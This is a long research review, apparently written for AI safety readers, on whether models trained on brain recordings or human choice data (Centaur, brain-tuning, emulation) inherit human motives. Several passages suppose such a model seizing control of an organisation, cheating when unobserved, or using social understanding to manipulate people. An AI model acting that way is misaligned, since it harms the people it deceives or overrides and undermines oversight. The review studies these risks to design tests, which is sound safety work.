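In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom accepts that a sufficiently accurate emulation could keep a person's beliefs, desires and personality. But he expects a cruder method to arrive first and produce a "distorted human-ish mind". He expects emulation research to lead even earlier to neuromorphic AI, which only borrows from the brain.

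He dislikes the neuromorphic route because its builders could succeed without understanding what they had built. He compares it to passing an exam by copying a classmate. Eth reports that Bostrom ranked it the least safe of the three routes, and explains that such a system would be messier than an AI designed from scratch.

*Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, from Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes emulation, responds to the worry that emulation research would spill over into AI. Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg concluded that the research might not help AI much, since it need not depend on understanding the brain's algorithms. That is plausible for slicing brains and tracing neurons, but the argument doesn't apply to models trained on brain recordings. Part of their appeal is also that they don't require understanding the brain, but fitting large networks to data is already AI research.

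Jilk and colleagues defend brain-inspired designs on the grounds that people already know a lot about human drives. This defence works only if the model has those drives in roughly human proportions. Suppose someone has a chance to seize control of an organisation, and the pull of the prize is 10 while the restraint from guilt, sympathy and fear of disgrace is 12. The person holds back. A model that captured 95% of the pull but 60% of the restraint would have a pull of 9.5 and a restraint of 7.2, so it would go ahead. A less accurate model that captured only 60% of each would have 6 against 7.2 and would hold back. A model that inherits human motives unevenly can therefore be more dangerous than one that inherits them all weakly.

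People can lose restraint while keeping other abilities. One form of frontotemporal dementia, a disease of the front and sides of the brain, often destroys tact, sympathy and self-control while memory is still fairly good. Someone testing only the patient's memory might notice nothing wrong.

There are reasons to expect a model trained on brain recordings to copy a person's drive more fully than their scruples. People pursue goals all day, so the recordings would contain many examples of it. Restraint shows mainly in rare moments of temptation, and often the only visible sign is that nothing happened. Training the model on tasks would then reward it for completing them, which would strengthen its drive and do little for its sense of guilt. A model with the opposite error, a person's scruples but little of their drive, would be safer but less useful, and developers would probably keep training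 it until it tried harder.

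## Does fitting human data reproduce the process behind it?

Emulator theorists and sceptics disagree about what a network that predicts well has learned. Many processes can fit the same data, but this doesn't settle the disagreement, because we would still need to know how often training produces the wrong one. Researchers have begun to test this by training a predictor, then examining its internals or its behaviour on new tasks for signs of the process that produced its data.

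### Accurate orbits, wrong laws

Planets make a good test case because physicists know what moves them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict where each planet would be next. In solar systems outside its training data, the transformer's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

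In Newton's mechanics, a planet's future follows from the system's state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. To test whether the network relied on anything like this state, the researchers invented 100 new tasks in which the right answer was a simple function of it. They fine-tuned the network on a small dataset for each task and examined its answers on other inputs. If it had organised its knowledge around the state, it would have given similar answers for orbits in similar states. Instead, its answers differed for orbits in very similar states, and it gave similar answers for orbits in very different ones.

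They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force of gravity on each planet, then ran software that searches for the formula behind a set of numbers. The correct formula is Newton's law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r². From five samples of solar systems, the software produced five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance. When the researchers gave a model the true state, the same search found Newton's law.

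The force test is a little unfair because the force depends on the planet's own mass, and an orbit shows almost nothing about that mass. A light planet and a heavy one follow nearly the same path. But the orbits do show how the force changes with distance, and all five formulas got that wrong too.

This is compatible with the finding of Ostrow and colleagues that small networks learn to encode variables they never observe, because a network can contain information about a hidden variable without using it on a new task. Decoding a "hunger" variable from a model trained on brain recordings would therefore not show that hunger drives what the model does.

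For simpler cases Vafa and colleagues define two scores. Write φ(x) for the true state after a history x, and m(x) for the answer the network gives after fine-tuning on a small invented task. Averaged over many such tasks,

respecting state = P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )
distinguishing state = P( m(x) ≠ m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

High scores on both mean that the network extrapolates as though it used the true state, which in the board game Othello is the position of the pieces. A transformer trained on Othello game transcripts chose legal moves about 90% of the time but scored only 0.70 and 0.62. An untrained network of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84.

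When the researchers used trained networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often got squares wrong but still got the list of legal next moves right. They had learned only as much of the board as they needed for the next move. A model that predicts human choices might similarly learn only as much about a person's motives as it needs to predict the next choice.

The failure is not inevitable. The networks scored high on a toy problem with very few possible states, and their scores dropped as the number of states grew. Vafa and colleagues also cite researchers who recovered Newton's law from orbital data after modifying their network's architecture. That favours building some of the known structure into a model, as the more modest proposals for using brain data do, over relying on training for prediction alone to produce it.

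### What Centaur predicts

For humans, we have no equation to compare a model against. The closest equivalent to the orbit study is *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The researchers wrote out 160 experiments as text, covering more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened so far in the experiment. Training left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total.

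The researchers scored predictions by negative log-likelihood. If p(t) is the probability the model gave to what the person actually did at choice t, then over T choices

NLL = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(t),

and lower is better. Tossing a coin between two options scores 0.69. On participants it had not trained on, Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the unmodified Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. Put as typical probabilities, Centaur gave about 64% to the choice the person made, and the others gave 56% and 57%.

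Centaur also did well on experiments that were not in its training data. One was a version of the two-step task, in which people choose a vehicle, then choose again where they arrive, in search of treasure. Centaur had trained on a version with spaceships. When the researchers replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, it still predicted people's choices better than Llama or a specialised model did (0.51, against 0.63 and 0.61; lower is better). It also beat Llama at predicting people's responses in logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of training.

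Marcel Binz, who led the work, told Science Focus (*This 'digital brain' could soon simulate ethically forbidden experiments*) that what happens inside Centaur "might be, to some extent, capturing actual cognitive processes". If so, Centaur would be a small-scale case of a model inheriting human cognitive processes without any brain data.

### Changing the task

Several groups then altered Centaur's tasks in ways that should change how a person responds. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, used the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best. They removed the instructions, replaced them with an order to always press J, or removed everything except the record of the participant's key presses. Without instructions or with the misleading ones, Centaur still predicted the original participants better than the specialised models did on all four tasks,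 and with only the key presses it did so on two. An earlier critique, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, also found that Centaur stayed well ahead of the specialised models when crucial information was removed from the instructions.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns in the data, such as a participant's tendency to repeat or alternate choices. Their conclusion is persuasive for the key-press condition. The order to press J is a weaker test, because the transcript that followed showed a participant who plainly wasn't obeying it, and a good predictor of that participant would ignore it too. Centaur also did worse in every altered condition than with the original text, so it made some use of the instructions.

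Asking Centaur to perform a task is a more direct test than asking it to predict what people will do. Jeffery Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested its short-term memory and reaction times. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), Centaur recalled as many as 256 digits, while people manage about seven, and gave reaction times of one millisecond. Its training data included people's errors on digit-span tests, which come from limited memory, but Centaur did not acquire that limit.

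Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* how a model can predict human choices well but behave unlike a human when it makes its own. Suppose a man plays one slot machine for 55 turns, notices that it has stopped paying, and plays another for the next 45. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices he makes after his first. But a model that applies the rule to its own previous choices never leaves the first machine.

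Their experiment resembled this example. One machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 turns the odds swapped. The researchers used a simple learning model, not real people, to generate the choices to be predicted. Centaur, which is Llama fine-tuned on human choices, predicted these choices better than Llama did. But when each model played for itself, Llama switched machines more like the learning model did, and some runs of Centaur never switched.

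The same researchers tested Centaur on the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn. Centaur didn't show this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur scored about as high as people on this task (54.1 points on average, against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. A model can match people's average score while making different choices, but that doesn't explain why the two studies disagree about exploration.

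Binz, of the Centaur team, agreed with critics in a 2025 interview with The New York Times that the model did not yet amount to a theory of the mind. Live Science covered Liu and Ding's findings in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, but the Centaur team had not answered the outlet's questions by publication.

Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), three of whom had earlier worked on Centaur, indirectly answer its critics in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*. They accept that Centaur diverges from people in places. They had AI agents develop theories of how people choose between two products, using only Centaur's simulated choices, and then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people. The best theory had an average squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for two textbook theories and 0.018 for theories developed from those same human experiments.

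This is a good defence of Centaur as a research tool. It gives much less support to the inheritance view, since the researchers' explanation is that a simulator only has to capture the regularities that distinguish one theory from another. They also note that their task suited Centaur, because the task resembled the training data and each choice was independent of the last.

### Resemblance to brain activity

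Binz and colleagues also used Centaur's internal activity to predict fMRI scans of 94 people playing the two-step task. They fitted a linear model that predicted activity in each brain region from Centaur's activity on the same task. Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's at every layer they examined, although Centaur had not been trained on brain data. The correlation peaked at about 0.37. On scans of five people reading sentences, fine-tuning improved the correlation by only 0.007.

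In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) aim to show how easily such resemblance arises. They gave ordinary language models a description of the game and an example of activity across 14 brain regions, then asked for the activity at each decision. The best model's answers had an average correlation of 0.93 with real scans.

Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the two correlations measure different things. If some regions are always more active than others, a model could score highly on the critique's measure by repeating the example it was shown. This would not work on Centaur's test, which scored each region separately and so rewarded only predictions of how that region's activity changed during the game. Still, the critique shows that a high correlation with brain data can mean very little, depending on how researchers calculate it.

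Da Pelo and colleagues also came close to Centaur's behavioural score on the two-step task with a general-purpose model that could look up information about the task. Their model scored 0.54 and Centaur scored 0.51, where lower is better. But when they removed information about the current turn's reward from what the model could look up, its score worsened to 0.67, almost as bad as tossing a coin. We can therefore learn little about Centaur from their near-match.

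Their most useful point is that a person playing the game learns from each reward, while Centaur's connections stay fixed as it plays. The standard theory describes this learning as a small adjustment to how much the person values each option. The treasure is also worth having to the person, if only because it adds to a payment or a sense of doing well, whereas in Centaur it is a phrase in the transcript that changes the probabilities of the next key press. An emulator theorist could answer that a brain also just turns one pattern of activity into the next. The theorist would then need to show that Centaur's pattern plays the role in its behaviour that wanting plays in a person's. Centaur's failure to leave a machine that has stopped giving rewards is evidence against that.

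The experiments provide little evidence about motivation. Most of the 160 concern learning and decision-making, and the instructions usually tell participants what to aim for, such as winning as many points as possible. Binz and colleagues did find that Centaur predicted people's choices well in a study of moral dilemmas and in economic games. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), which argues against using such models in place of people, describes a comparison of GPT-3.5 with human participants on 464 moral scenarios, from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. Such tests measure whether a model can predict what people would choose or condemn, which even an untrustworthy person can do.

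### A virtual rat that came to resemble a real one

The virtual rat that Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024 is the best evidence that a model can arrive at the brain's own solution. Its network learned from movement alone. At each moment, it received the movements a real rat was about to make and the current state of the simulated body, and it learned through reinforcement learning to compute the forces that would reproduce those movements.

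The researchers then compared the network with recordings from two areas of real rats' brains that help control movement, the motor cortex and part of the striatum, which lies deeper in the brain. The network's activity predicted the neurons' activity better than any measured feature of the rats' movements did. This comparison is more demanding than many because movement was the obvious alternative explanation for the neurons' activity.

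In 2025 the researchers published an *Author Correction*. A bug in their code had periodically dropped spikes from some cells, so their quality filters had excluded usable cells. They fixed the code and reanalysed the recordings. Excluding usable cells is more likely to weaken a resemblance than to create one.

The network probably converged on something like the rat's solution because both faced the same problem. For a given body under the laws of physics, only some ways of turning an intended movement into forces work well. Perception may be similar, since any system that recognises objects has to cope with the same changes in lighting and viewing angle.

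Motives are less constrained in this way. A rat can cross a cage to find food, reach its pups or escape a noise, using the same leg control each time. The experimenters also gave the virtual rat its next movement at every moment, so it had nothing to decide. Convergence in movement shows that artificial networks don't always find alien solutions, but it is only weak evidence about goals.

### Stimulating and silencing neurons

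Unlike these comparisons with brains, a perturbation test involves changing something in a brain. Researchers train a model on recordings of undisturbed activity, then stimulate or silence particular neurons in the animal and check whether the model predicts what happens.

A small example shows why this is harder than ordinary prediction. Suppose neuron B always fires just after neuron A, at 0.8 times its rate. A might be driving B:

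B(t+1) = 0.8 A(t)

Or a third neuron C, which nobody has recorded, might be driving both:

A(t) = C(t), B(t+1) = 0.8 C(t)

The recordings of A and B are identical in the two cases, so a model that learned the wrong arrangement would still predict them perfectly. If researchers silence A, B stops firing in the first case but keeps firing as before in the second.

A longer recording doesn't solve the problem here. Takens's theorem shows that a history of readings can be used to reconstruct the states a system passes through by itself. Silencing A while C keeps firing puts the brain into a state it never reaches by itself, so recordings of the undisturbed brain contain no example of it. Ordinary variation in the brain would sometimes separate A from C and give the model some evidence, but the more closely the two usually match, the longer researchers would have to record.

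The same problem arises with motives. If a region that tracks expected praise is always active just before someone helps a colleague, a model may learn that expecting praise causes the helping. But concern for the colleague might have caused both the activity and the helping, through neurons the electrodes missed. The model would then predict that the person will stop helping when they no longer expect praise, and if it controlled a body, it too would stop helping.

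### Tests that would separate the views

A fair perturbation test would train a model only on undisturbed recordings and have it predict the effects of many separate interventions. Its score should be compared with a baseline that predicts no change except in the neurons the researchers touched, and with how well one animal's response predicts another's, which gives a realistic target. As recordings grow, accuracy on undisturbed activity and accuracy on interventions should rise together if emulator theory is right, while a foreign predictor's accuracy on interventions should level off first.

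Researchers could also adapt the probe that Vafa and colleagues used on orbits. The probe requires knowing the true state, and nobody can observe a person's motives directly, but experimenters can assign some. They could record volunteers' brain activity on the same puzzles while paying half for speed and half for accuracy, then fine-tune the trained model on a small, unrelated labelling task whose answer depends only on the volunteer's goal. A model that represents the goals themselves should extend the labels correctly to new puzzles, even when a volunteer paid for speed and one paid for accuracy make the same moves. A goal set by a payment is much shallower than loyalty or honesty, so a model that failed even this test would be a poor candidate for inheriting either.

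Letting the model act for itself, as Namazova and colleagues did with slot machines, would test something different. The circumstances should change partway through so that habit and motive lead to different actions, and researchers should compare the model's whole sequence of actions with those of people facing the same change. Tests that alter an animal's bodily needs apply this idea to drives. A comparison model trained on equally costly behavioural data would also test the more modest view.

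Surgeons already perform some of these interventions when they stimulate the brains of awake patients. A model trained on a patient's earlier recordings could predict which electrodes would produce an urge and what the patient would want to do. After the surgeon applied the current, the patient could say whether the prediction was right.

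## What training on brain data has done to models' judgement and behaviour

Brain-tuning, which trains an existing AI model further on recordings of people's brains, is another way to test whether models can pick up human traits from brain data. It has made models somewhat better at perception and language, but it showed no benefit in the one direct test on moral judgement.

### How brain-tuning works

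Much of this research comes from Mariya Toneva's group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) tuned three speech models, each with about 90 million parameters. They used fMRI recordings of eight people listening to 27 stories from the Moth Radio Hour podcast, 6.4 hours in all.

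1. Match the scans to the sound. Because fMRI lags behind neural activity, a scan reflects what the listener heard over roughly the previous ten seconds. The researchers account for this delay when they pair each scan with audio.
2. Discard unreliable measurements. An fMRI image consists of voxels, which are small blocks of brain tissue. If a voxel responds differently each time a person hears the same story, its signal is mostly noise. Between 30,000 and 50,000 voxels per person passed this check.
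3. Add an output layer. It averages the network's activity over the clip, o₁ to o_N, and turns the average into one predicted number for each voxel:

   ŷ = W · (o₁ + … + o_N) / N

4. Adjust the network. Training lowers the squared error ‖ŷ − y‖², where y is the real scan. It changes the weights W and also the network's own layers, so the model ends up processing speech differently.
5. Test the model on something else. The researchers see how well its activity predicts scans from a story they kept back. Then they try the model on separate tasks, such as recognising words.

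An improvement at the last step might come from the extra training itself rather than the brain data. Moussa and colleagues therefore trained comparison models in the same way on scans shuffled in blocks so that they no longer matched the audio. They trained others on the stories alone, or on the internal activity of a larger speech model or a text model.

Such controls matter because models can do well while ignoring brain data. *The Capacity of Thought* (2026) describes an attempt to get a small Llama model to use people's fMRI scans to work out the meaning of what they were hearing. The model bypassed the noisy scans and relied on its ability to predict text. The paper concludes that such studies must report "blind" controls, which show how well a model does without useful brain data.

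### The test on moral judgement

Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) tried the method on moral judgement in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, and knew of no earlier attempt. Their scans came from a 2013 study by Jorie Koster-Hale and colleagues, in which people read scenarios where someone did something moral, immoral or neutral, and rated the act from 1 to 4. Some of the wrongs were deliberate and others accidental. The behavioural data came from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral questions, specifically its commonsense section on the morality of everyday actions.

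The researchers used four text models, BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-v2-xlarge, which range from 108 million to 864 million parameters. One output layer answered the ETHICS questions, and another predicted activity in 1,024 brain regions. They trained some models only on ETHICS, some on both datasets together, and some on one and then the other. Reading a scenario takes many seconds and so spans several scans, and the researchers had to choose which to use. They tried an average of all the scans, the middle one, one for each of the four sentences, and one near the end that allowed for the delay before blood flow responds to brain activity. The last choice tended to give the best accuracy. They did 450 training runs.

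They first asked whether tuning made the models more brain-like. They measured this with a brain score, the correlation between real scans and predictions made from a model's internal activity. DeBERTa scored 0.271 before any tuning, 0.266 after training on ETHICS, and 0.273 after training on ETHICS and fMRI together. The 0.002 rise over the untuned model is about a fiftieth of the standard deviation of the scores. Training on fMRI first and ETHICS afterwards lowered DeBERTa's score to 0.237. With both kinds of data, BERT-large went from 0.217 to 0.213 and RoBERTa from 0.173 to 0.156. The models scored no better in regions linked to moral reasoning than in visual regions, which the researchers had included as a control.

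They also tested whether the scans improved the models' moral judgement. The table gives the percentage of ETHICS test questions each model answered correctly, averaged over its runs, with the best run in brackets.

| Model | Trained on ETHICS only | Trained on ETHICS and fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3 (71.7) | 57.0 (73.7) |
| BERT-large | 59.2 (79.3) | 62.0 (85.4) |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0 (91.8) | 80.6 (91.4) |
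| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1 (92.3) | 52.9 (70.0) |

The fMRI data appear to help BERT-large and hurt DeBERTa, but neither difference is good evidence of an effect. DeBERTa's average of 64.1 comes from three runs, with a reported range of 49.9 to 90.2. Guessing gets about half of these questions right, so the model seems to have learned nothing in some runs. Karpov and colleagues reasonably conclude that the data did not improve accuracy, but with runs this variable, they could easily have missed a real gain of two or three points.

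The usual explanations for the result are old models, scarce data and a coarse signal. The models' size is a weak explanation, because the speech models that benefited from brain-tuning were smaller than any of these four. Karpov and colleagues emphasise the shortage of data and call for more recordings of moral reasoning. The coarse signal probably mattered too. They averaged each scan into 1,024 regional values, which could erase fine patterns that separate one moral judgement from another, whereas the speech researchers kept at least 30,000 voxels.

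The scans may also have contained little information about the judgement beyond what the model could get from reading the scenario. If so, more data of the same kind would not help. To find out, researchers would need scans of people judging scenarios whose text leaves open what they will decide.

### Where brain data has helped

The results for speech are much better. Brain-tuning improved predictions of new scans in the brain's language regions by about 30% for two of the three models Moussa and colleagues tried, while training on shuffled scans made predictions worse. After brain-tuning, all three models did better on almost every separate task, from recognising words to identifying types of sentence. The exception was recognising a speaker's emotion, where one model improved slightly and the other two got slightly worse.

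A follow-up, *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025), tuned a single model on three people's scans. The model's predictions of brain activity improved by up to 50%, and it needed only a fifth as much data from a new person to match the untuned model. The improvement carried over to sixteen people listening to a different story in a different study. Training on each person's scans in turn also worked better than training on the group's average, which is encouraging for pooling data from many brains without averaging out their differences.

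Moussa and Toneva also compared their model with one tuned on the internal activity of Llama 2, a text model, instead of brain scans. On the two separate tasks they tested, the brain-tuned model caught up with the Llama-tuned one as its data increased, but did not outperform it. The speech model learned something about meaning from the scans, but it could learn this just as well from a text model.

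Still, what models learn from one kind of brain recording can carry over to another. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports tuning a speech model on scans from three people who had each listened to 18 to 20 hours of stories. The researchers then froze the model and used its activity to predict recordings from electrodes on the surface of other people's brains. Tuning on the scans improved the predictions, even though the scanner had taken only one image every two seconds and the electrode data had twenty readings a second.

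Text models have benefited too. *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models* extends the method to recordings of bilingual readers. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) instead trained versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama to predict brain activity badly while remaining good at predicting text. An output layer learned to predict the scans, while the rest of the network learned to make its activity useless to that layer. A comparison model had the same training with the scans in the wrong order.

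On more than 200 language tests, the models that had lost their resemblance to the brain generally did worse than the comparison models, although the results for GPT-2 were weaker. Merlin and Toneva take this as evidence that resemblance to the brain matters for linguistic competence. But activity in the brain's language regions depends partly on what sentences mean, so removing everything in a network that predicts this activity will also remove some of its information about meaning, whether or not the network processes language as people do.

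Merlin and Toneva also tuned models towards the brain, and these did better than the comparison models in every setting. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only the comparison models had gone through the reversed training, so the two groups differed in more than the scans used to train them. The brain-tuned models did better than the original, untuned models in most settings but not all.

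The positive result closest to judgement comes from *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* (Xiao, Du and Lin, 2026), which used scans of people doing deductive reasoning. It reports that the internal activity of language models partly matches these scans, and that the scans can be used to improve the models. This matters for the more modest view of brain data because it suggests that the method can help with more than hearing and reading. But deductive problems have right answers that people of any character can find, so getting better at them doesn't show that a model has gained human motivations or trustworthiness.

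In 2022, Joel Dapello, James DiCarlo and colleagues trained an image-recognition network to match recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area that primates use to recognise objects. According to MIT News' *When computer vision works more like a brain*, this made the network's vision more like a person's and made it more robust to adversarial images, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, to fool a network. Shao, Ren and colleagues note in a conference abstract that recent work has found a similar effect with human brain data.

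A network can become better at resisting adversarial images without becoming more like a brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) examined nine networks trained directly to resist such images and found them no more similar to macaque visual cortex than ordinary networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) states a related conclusion in its title. Resisting adversarial images is a human-like ability, but it does not show that a system works as human vision does.

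### Sarcasm, reward and error signals

A few studies have used brain signals more closely related to social life and motivation. In *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition*, Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva (2025) tuned a video and audio model to predict activity in the superior temporal sulcus, a fold at the side of the brain that helps people interpret what others intend and feel. They used scans of six people watching the first three seasons of the sitcom *Friends*, about 28 hours.

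The tuned models got better at detecting sarcasm in clips from sitcoms, even after the researchers removed the clips from *Friends*. Training on the episodes without the scans did not produce this gain. But the tuned models did no better at recognising emotion and sentiment in YouTube videos of people talking to a camera. The researchers conclude that the gains did not generalise to contexts unlike the training data.

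Sceptics of inheritance would expect this pattern, although the study covered only six people and one model. The researchers didn't compare their models with models tuned on shuffled scans, so the sarcasm result is also less secure than the speech results. At the reliability threshold used in earlier studies, some viewers had no usable voxels in the region, so the researchers lowered it, which left between 100 and 700 voxels per person. Brain signals may get harder to use as research moves from hearing towards social judgement.

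Research on reward is at an earlier stage. In a 2026 survey, Donoso rated the available research on valuation as "low". The studies he lists mostly use EEG to detect a person's response to reward or error and pass it to a robot that is learning a task. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) continues this work, and *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) moves towards using neural signals as feedback more generally.

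These experiments use a person's brain activity to rate a robot's behaviour. When a volunteer watches the robot reach for the wrong block, the EEG registers the volunteer's sense that something has gone wrong, and the robot gets a lower reward. The robot learns which movements provoke that response, but not why the volunteer objects to them.

Donoso would like to go further and use fMRI to record five regions involved in valuation at once, including the ventral striatum, which responds to expected reward, and the amygdala, which responds to emotionally important things. Some of this activity is automatic, so he thinks it could be more objective than the ratings people give. That is plausible for simple preferences, but people don't necessarily endorse their automatic responses. For example, many people briefly envy a friend's success and then congratulate the friend sincerely, and a model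 trained on the first response would learn the envy instead of the goodwill.

### Why better perception is not better values

Brain-tuning works for speech because the brain and the model both have to extract meaning from the same sounds. Given "the bank was steep", both a listener and a speech model have to work out that the bank belongs to a river. If the listener's brain scans carry any trace of how they did it, training on those scans pushes the model towards a better interpretation.

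Improving a model's social understanding doesn't necessarily improve its values. A model can become much better at recognising that a remark is cruel and still be just as likely to make one. Policzer and colleagues note that better social understanding could also help AI systems manipulate people.

The volunteers in these experiments also mostly listened to stories, read a chapter of *Harry Potter* or watched television. They had no decisions to make and nothing to gain or lose, so the data probably lacked the brain activity involved in resisting temptation. The researchers selected voxels that responded reliably to the story, which is sensible for studying language but favours activity that depends on the story over activity that depends on the listener's character.

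Karpov and colleagues used brain data from people making moral judgements, but those people were judging strangers in made-up scenarios. As with Centaur's moral tests, even a large improvement on the ETHICS benchmark would have shown only that a model could predict what people condemn.

Defenders of brain data could fairly object that nobody has yet tuned a model on the right signals. The failure in moral judgement is therefore only weak evidence against their view, and the successes in perception and language are only weak evidence for it.

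### An experiment on moral choices

A better experiment would scan people while they make choices that require some sacrifice. Volunteers could decide whether to report that the experimenter had overpaid them, or whether to keep a promise to another volunteer after it had become inconvenient. Researchers would also need to see how people behave when they can't be caught. Psychologists can test this in a scanner by having volunteers privately guess the result of each coin flip, then earn money each time they say they were right. No one can tell whether a particular report is honest, but only about one in 25,000 honest volunteers would report 70 or more correct guesses out of 100.

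The researchers would then train copies of one current language model on different data.

| Training data | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| The volunteers' choices | How much a model learns from behaviour alone |
| The choices and the matching scans | Whether brain data adds anything |
| The choices and shuffled scans | Whether any gain comes merely from extra training |
| The choices and as many further choices as the scanning budget would buy | Whether the money would have been better spent on behaviour |
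| The choices and another AI model's internal activity | Whether any rich signal would do as well |

Each copy would face choices made by new volunteers and dilemmas unlike any in the training data. If the training choices concerned money, the unfamiliar dilemmas could concern secrets, loyalty or the chance to take control of a group. Each copy should also act for itself in simulated situations with something to gain by cheating. For each kind of test, the researchers would calculate

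benefit of brain data = score with matching scans − score with shuffled scans.

If the model is learning the process behind the volunteers' choices, the benefit should hold up or even grow on the unfamiliar dilemmas.

The experiment would be much more informative if researchers divided the volunteers into those who seem to have cheated on the coin flips and those who seem not to have, matching the groups for age and background. They could then train one copy of the model on each group, using only trials in which both groups made the same choices, such as those in which they knew the experimenter could check. The training data would have the same behaviour but different scans. If the copy trained on the cheaters' scans became more likely than the other to cheat when unobserved, the scans would have to contain something about character that the behaviour did not show.

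The experiment would also need far more consistent training runs than the moral-judgement study had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points between two sets of runs, at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

runs in each set, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. One group of BERT-large runs in the study by Karpov and colleagues had a standard deviation of nearly 15 points. At that level, detecting a gain of 3 points takes about 390 runs for each kind of training data. If more stable training reduced the standard deviation to 2 points, seven runs would be enough.

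The number of volunteers would matter even more, because running the training again would not correct for an unusual group of people. Differences in character between people may also be small compared with the noise in an fMRI scan. So a negative result from a few dozen volunteers would not refute emulator theory, whose defenders could ask for electrode recordings and more data. A positive result would be easier to interpret, and researchers could check it by repeating the experiment with new volunteers.

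## Whether recordings contain the drives: hypothalamus, brainstem and neuromodulators

Better scans and more volunteers would support the view that models inherit human motivations only if the recordings capture the brain activity that produces those motivations. Much of that activity may occur in small structures deep in the brain, from which researchers have very little human data. If so, a model could train on a lot of brain activity and still lack the person's drives, which are innate sources of motivation such as hunger, fear and care for offspring.

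### Byrnes's learning and steering systems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, makes the most detailed argument for this worry. His *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, divides the brain into two systems.

Byrnes defines the learning system as the cortex (in which he includes the hippocampus and part of the amygdala), the striatum and the cerebellum. Together they make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. He thinks they learn from scratch, like a neural network that starts with random weights. Genes supply the learning rules and the large-scale wiring, but the system produces nothing useful until experience has shaped it.

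The steering system consists mainly of the hypothalamus, an almond-sized region at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, thirst and body temperature, and the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. Genes specify most of its circuits, which work from birth. Some circuits run reflexes directly. Others send rewards and other training signals to the learning system, which is why Byrnes calls this the "steering" system. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay that supports the theory, explains that squirrels and humans have much the same learning machinery, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn social deception because different signals train it.

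A person may feel ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, but inherited circuits contain no concept of a scientist. To explain how such a thought could affect them, Byrnes proposes that the brain contains hundreds or thousands of small learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors and expects to find mostly in the striatum. Each receives input from many neurons in the learning system and learns to predict one steering signal, such as the one that precedes crying. Inputs that improve the prediction keep their influence and the rest lose it. Eventually the thought of the scientist's disapproval is enough to trigger the prediction, and the steering system reacts to it.

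If Byrnes is right, a person's values are spread across concepts in the cortex, drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the learned links between them in the striatum. Human brain recordings cover the concepts far better than the drives or the links.

### How far neuroscientists accept the division

Byrnes says he isn't sure whether his view is mainstream, because few neuroscientists have asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. He thinks Randall O'Reilly and Jeff Hawkins probably agree with him, and says George Ellis and Mark Solms divided the brain in nearly the same way in a 2017 book. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably disagree, since they think evolution built specialised abilities into the cortex. Researchers who compare the newborn cortex to a network pretrained by evolution would probably disagree too.

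Newborns ought to provide a test, because anything useful they do at birth should come from outside the learning system. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph arguing that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth. But he warns that evidence from infants is hard to interpret. A three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn, and psychologists have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue.

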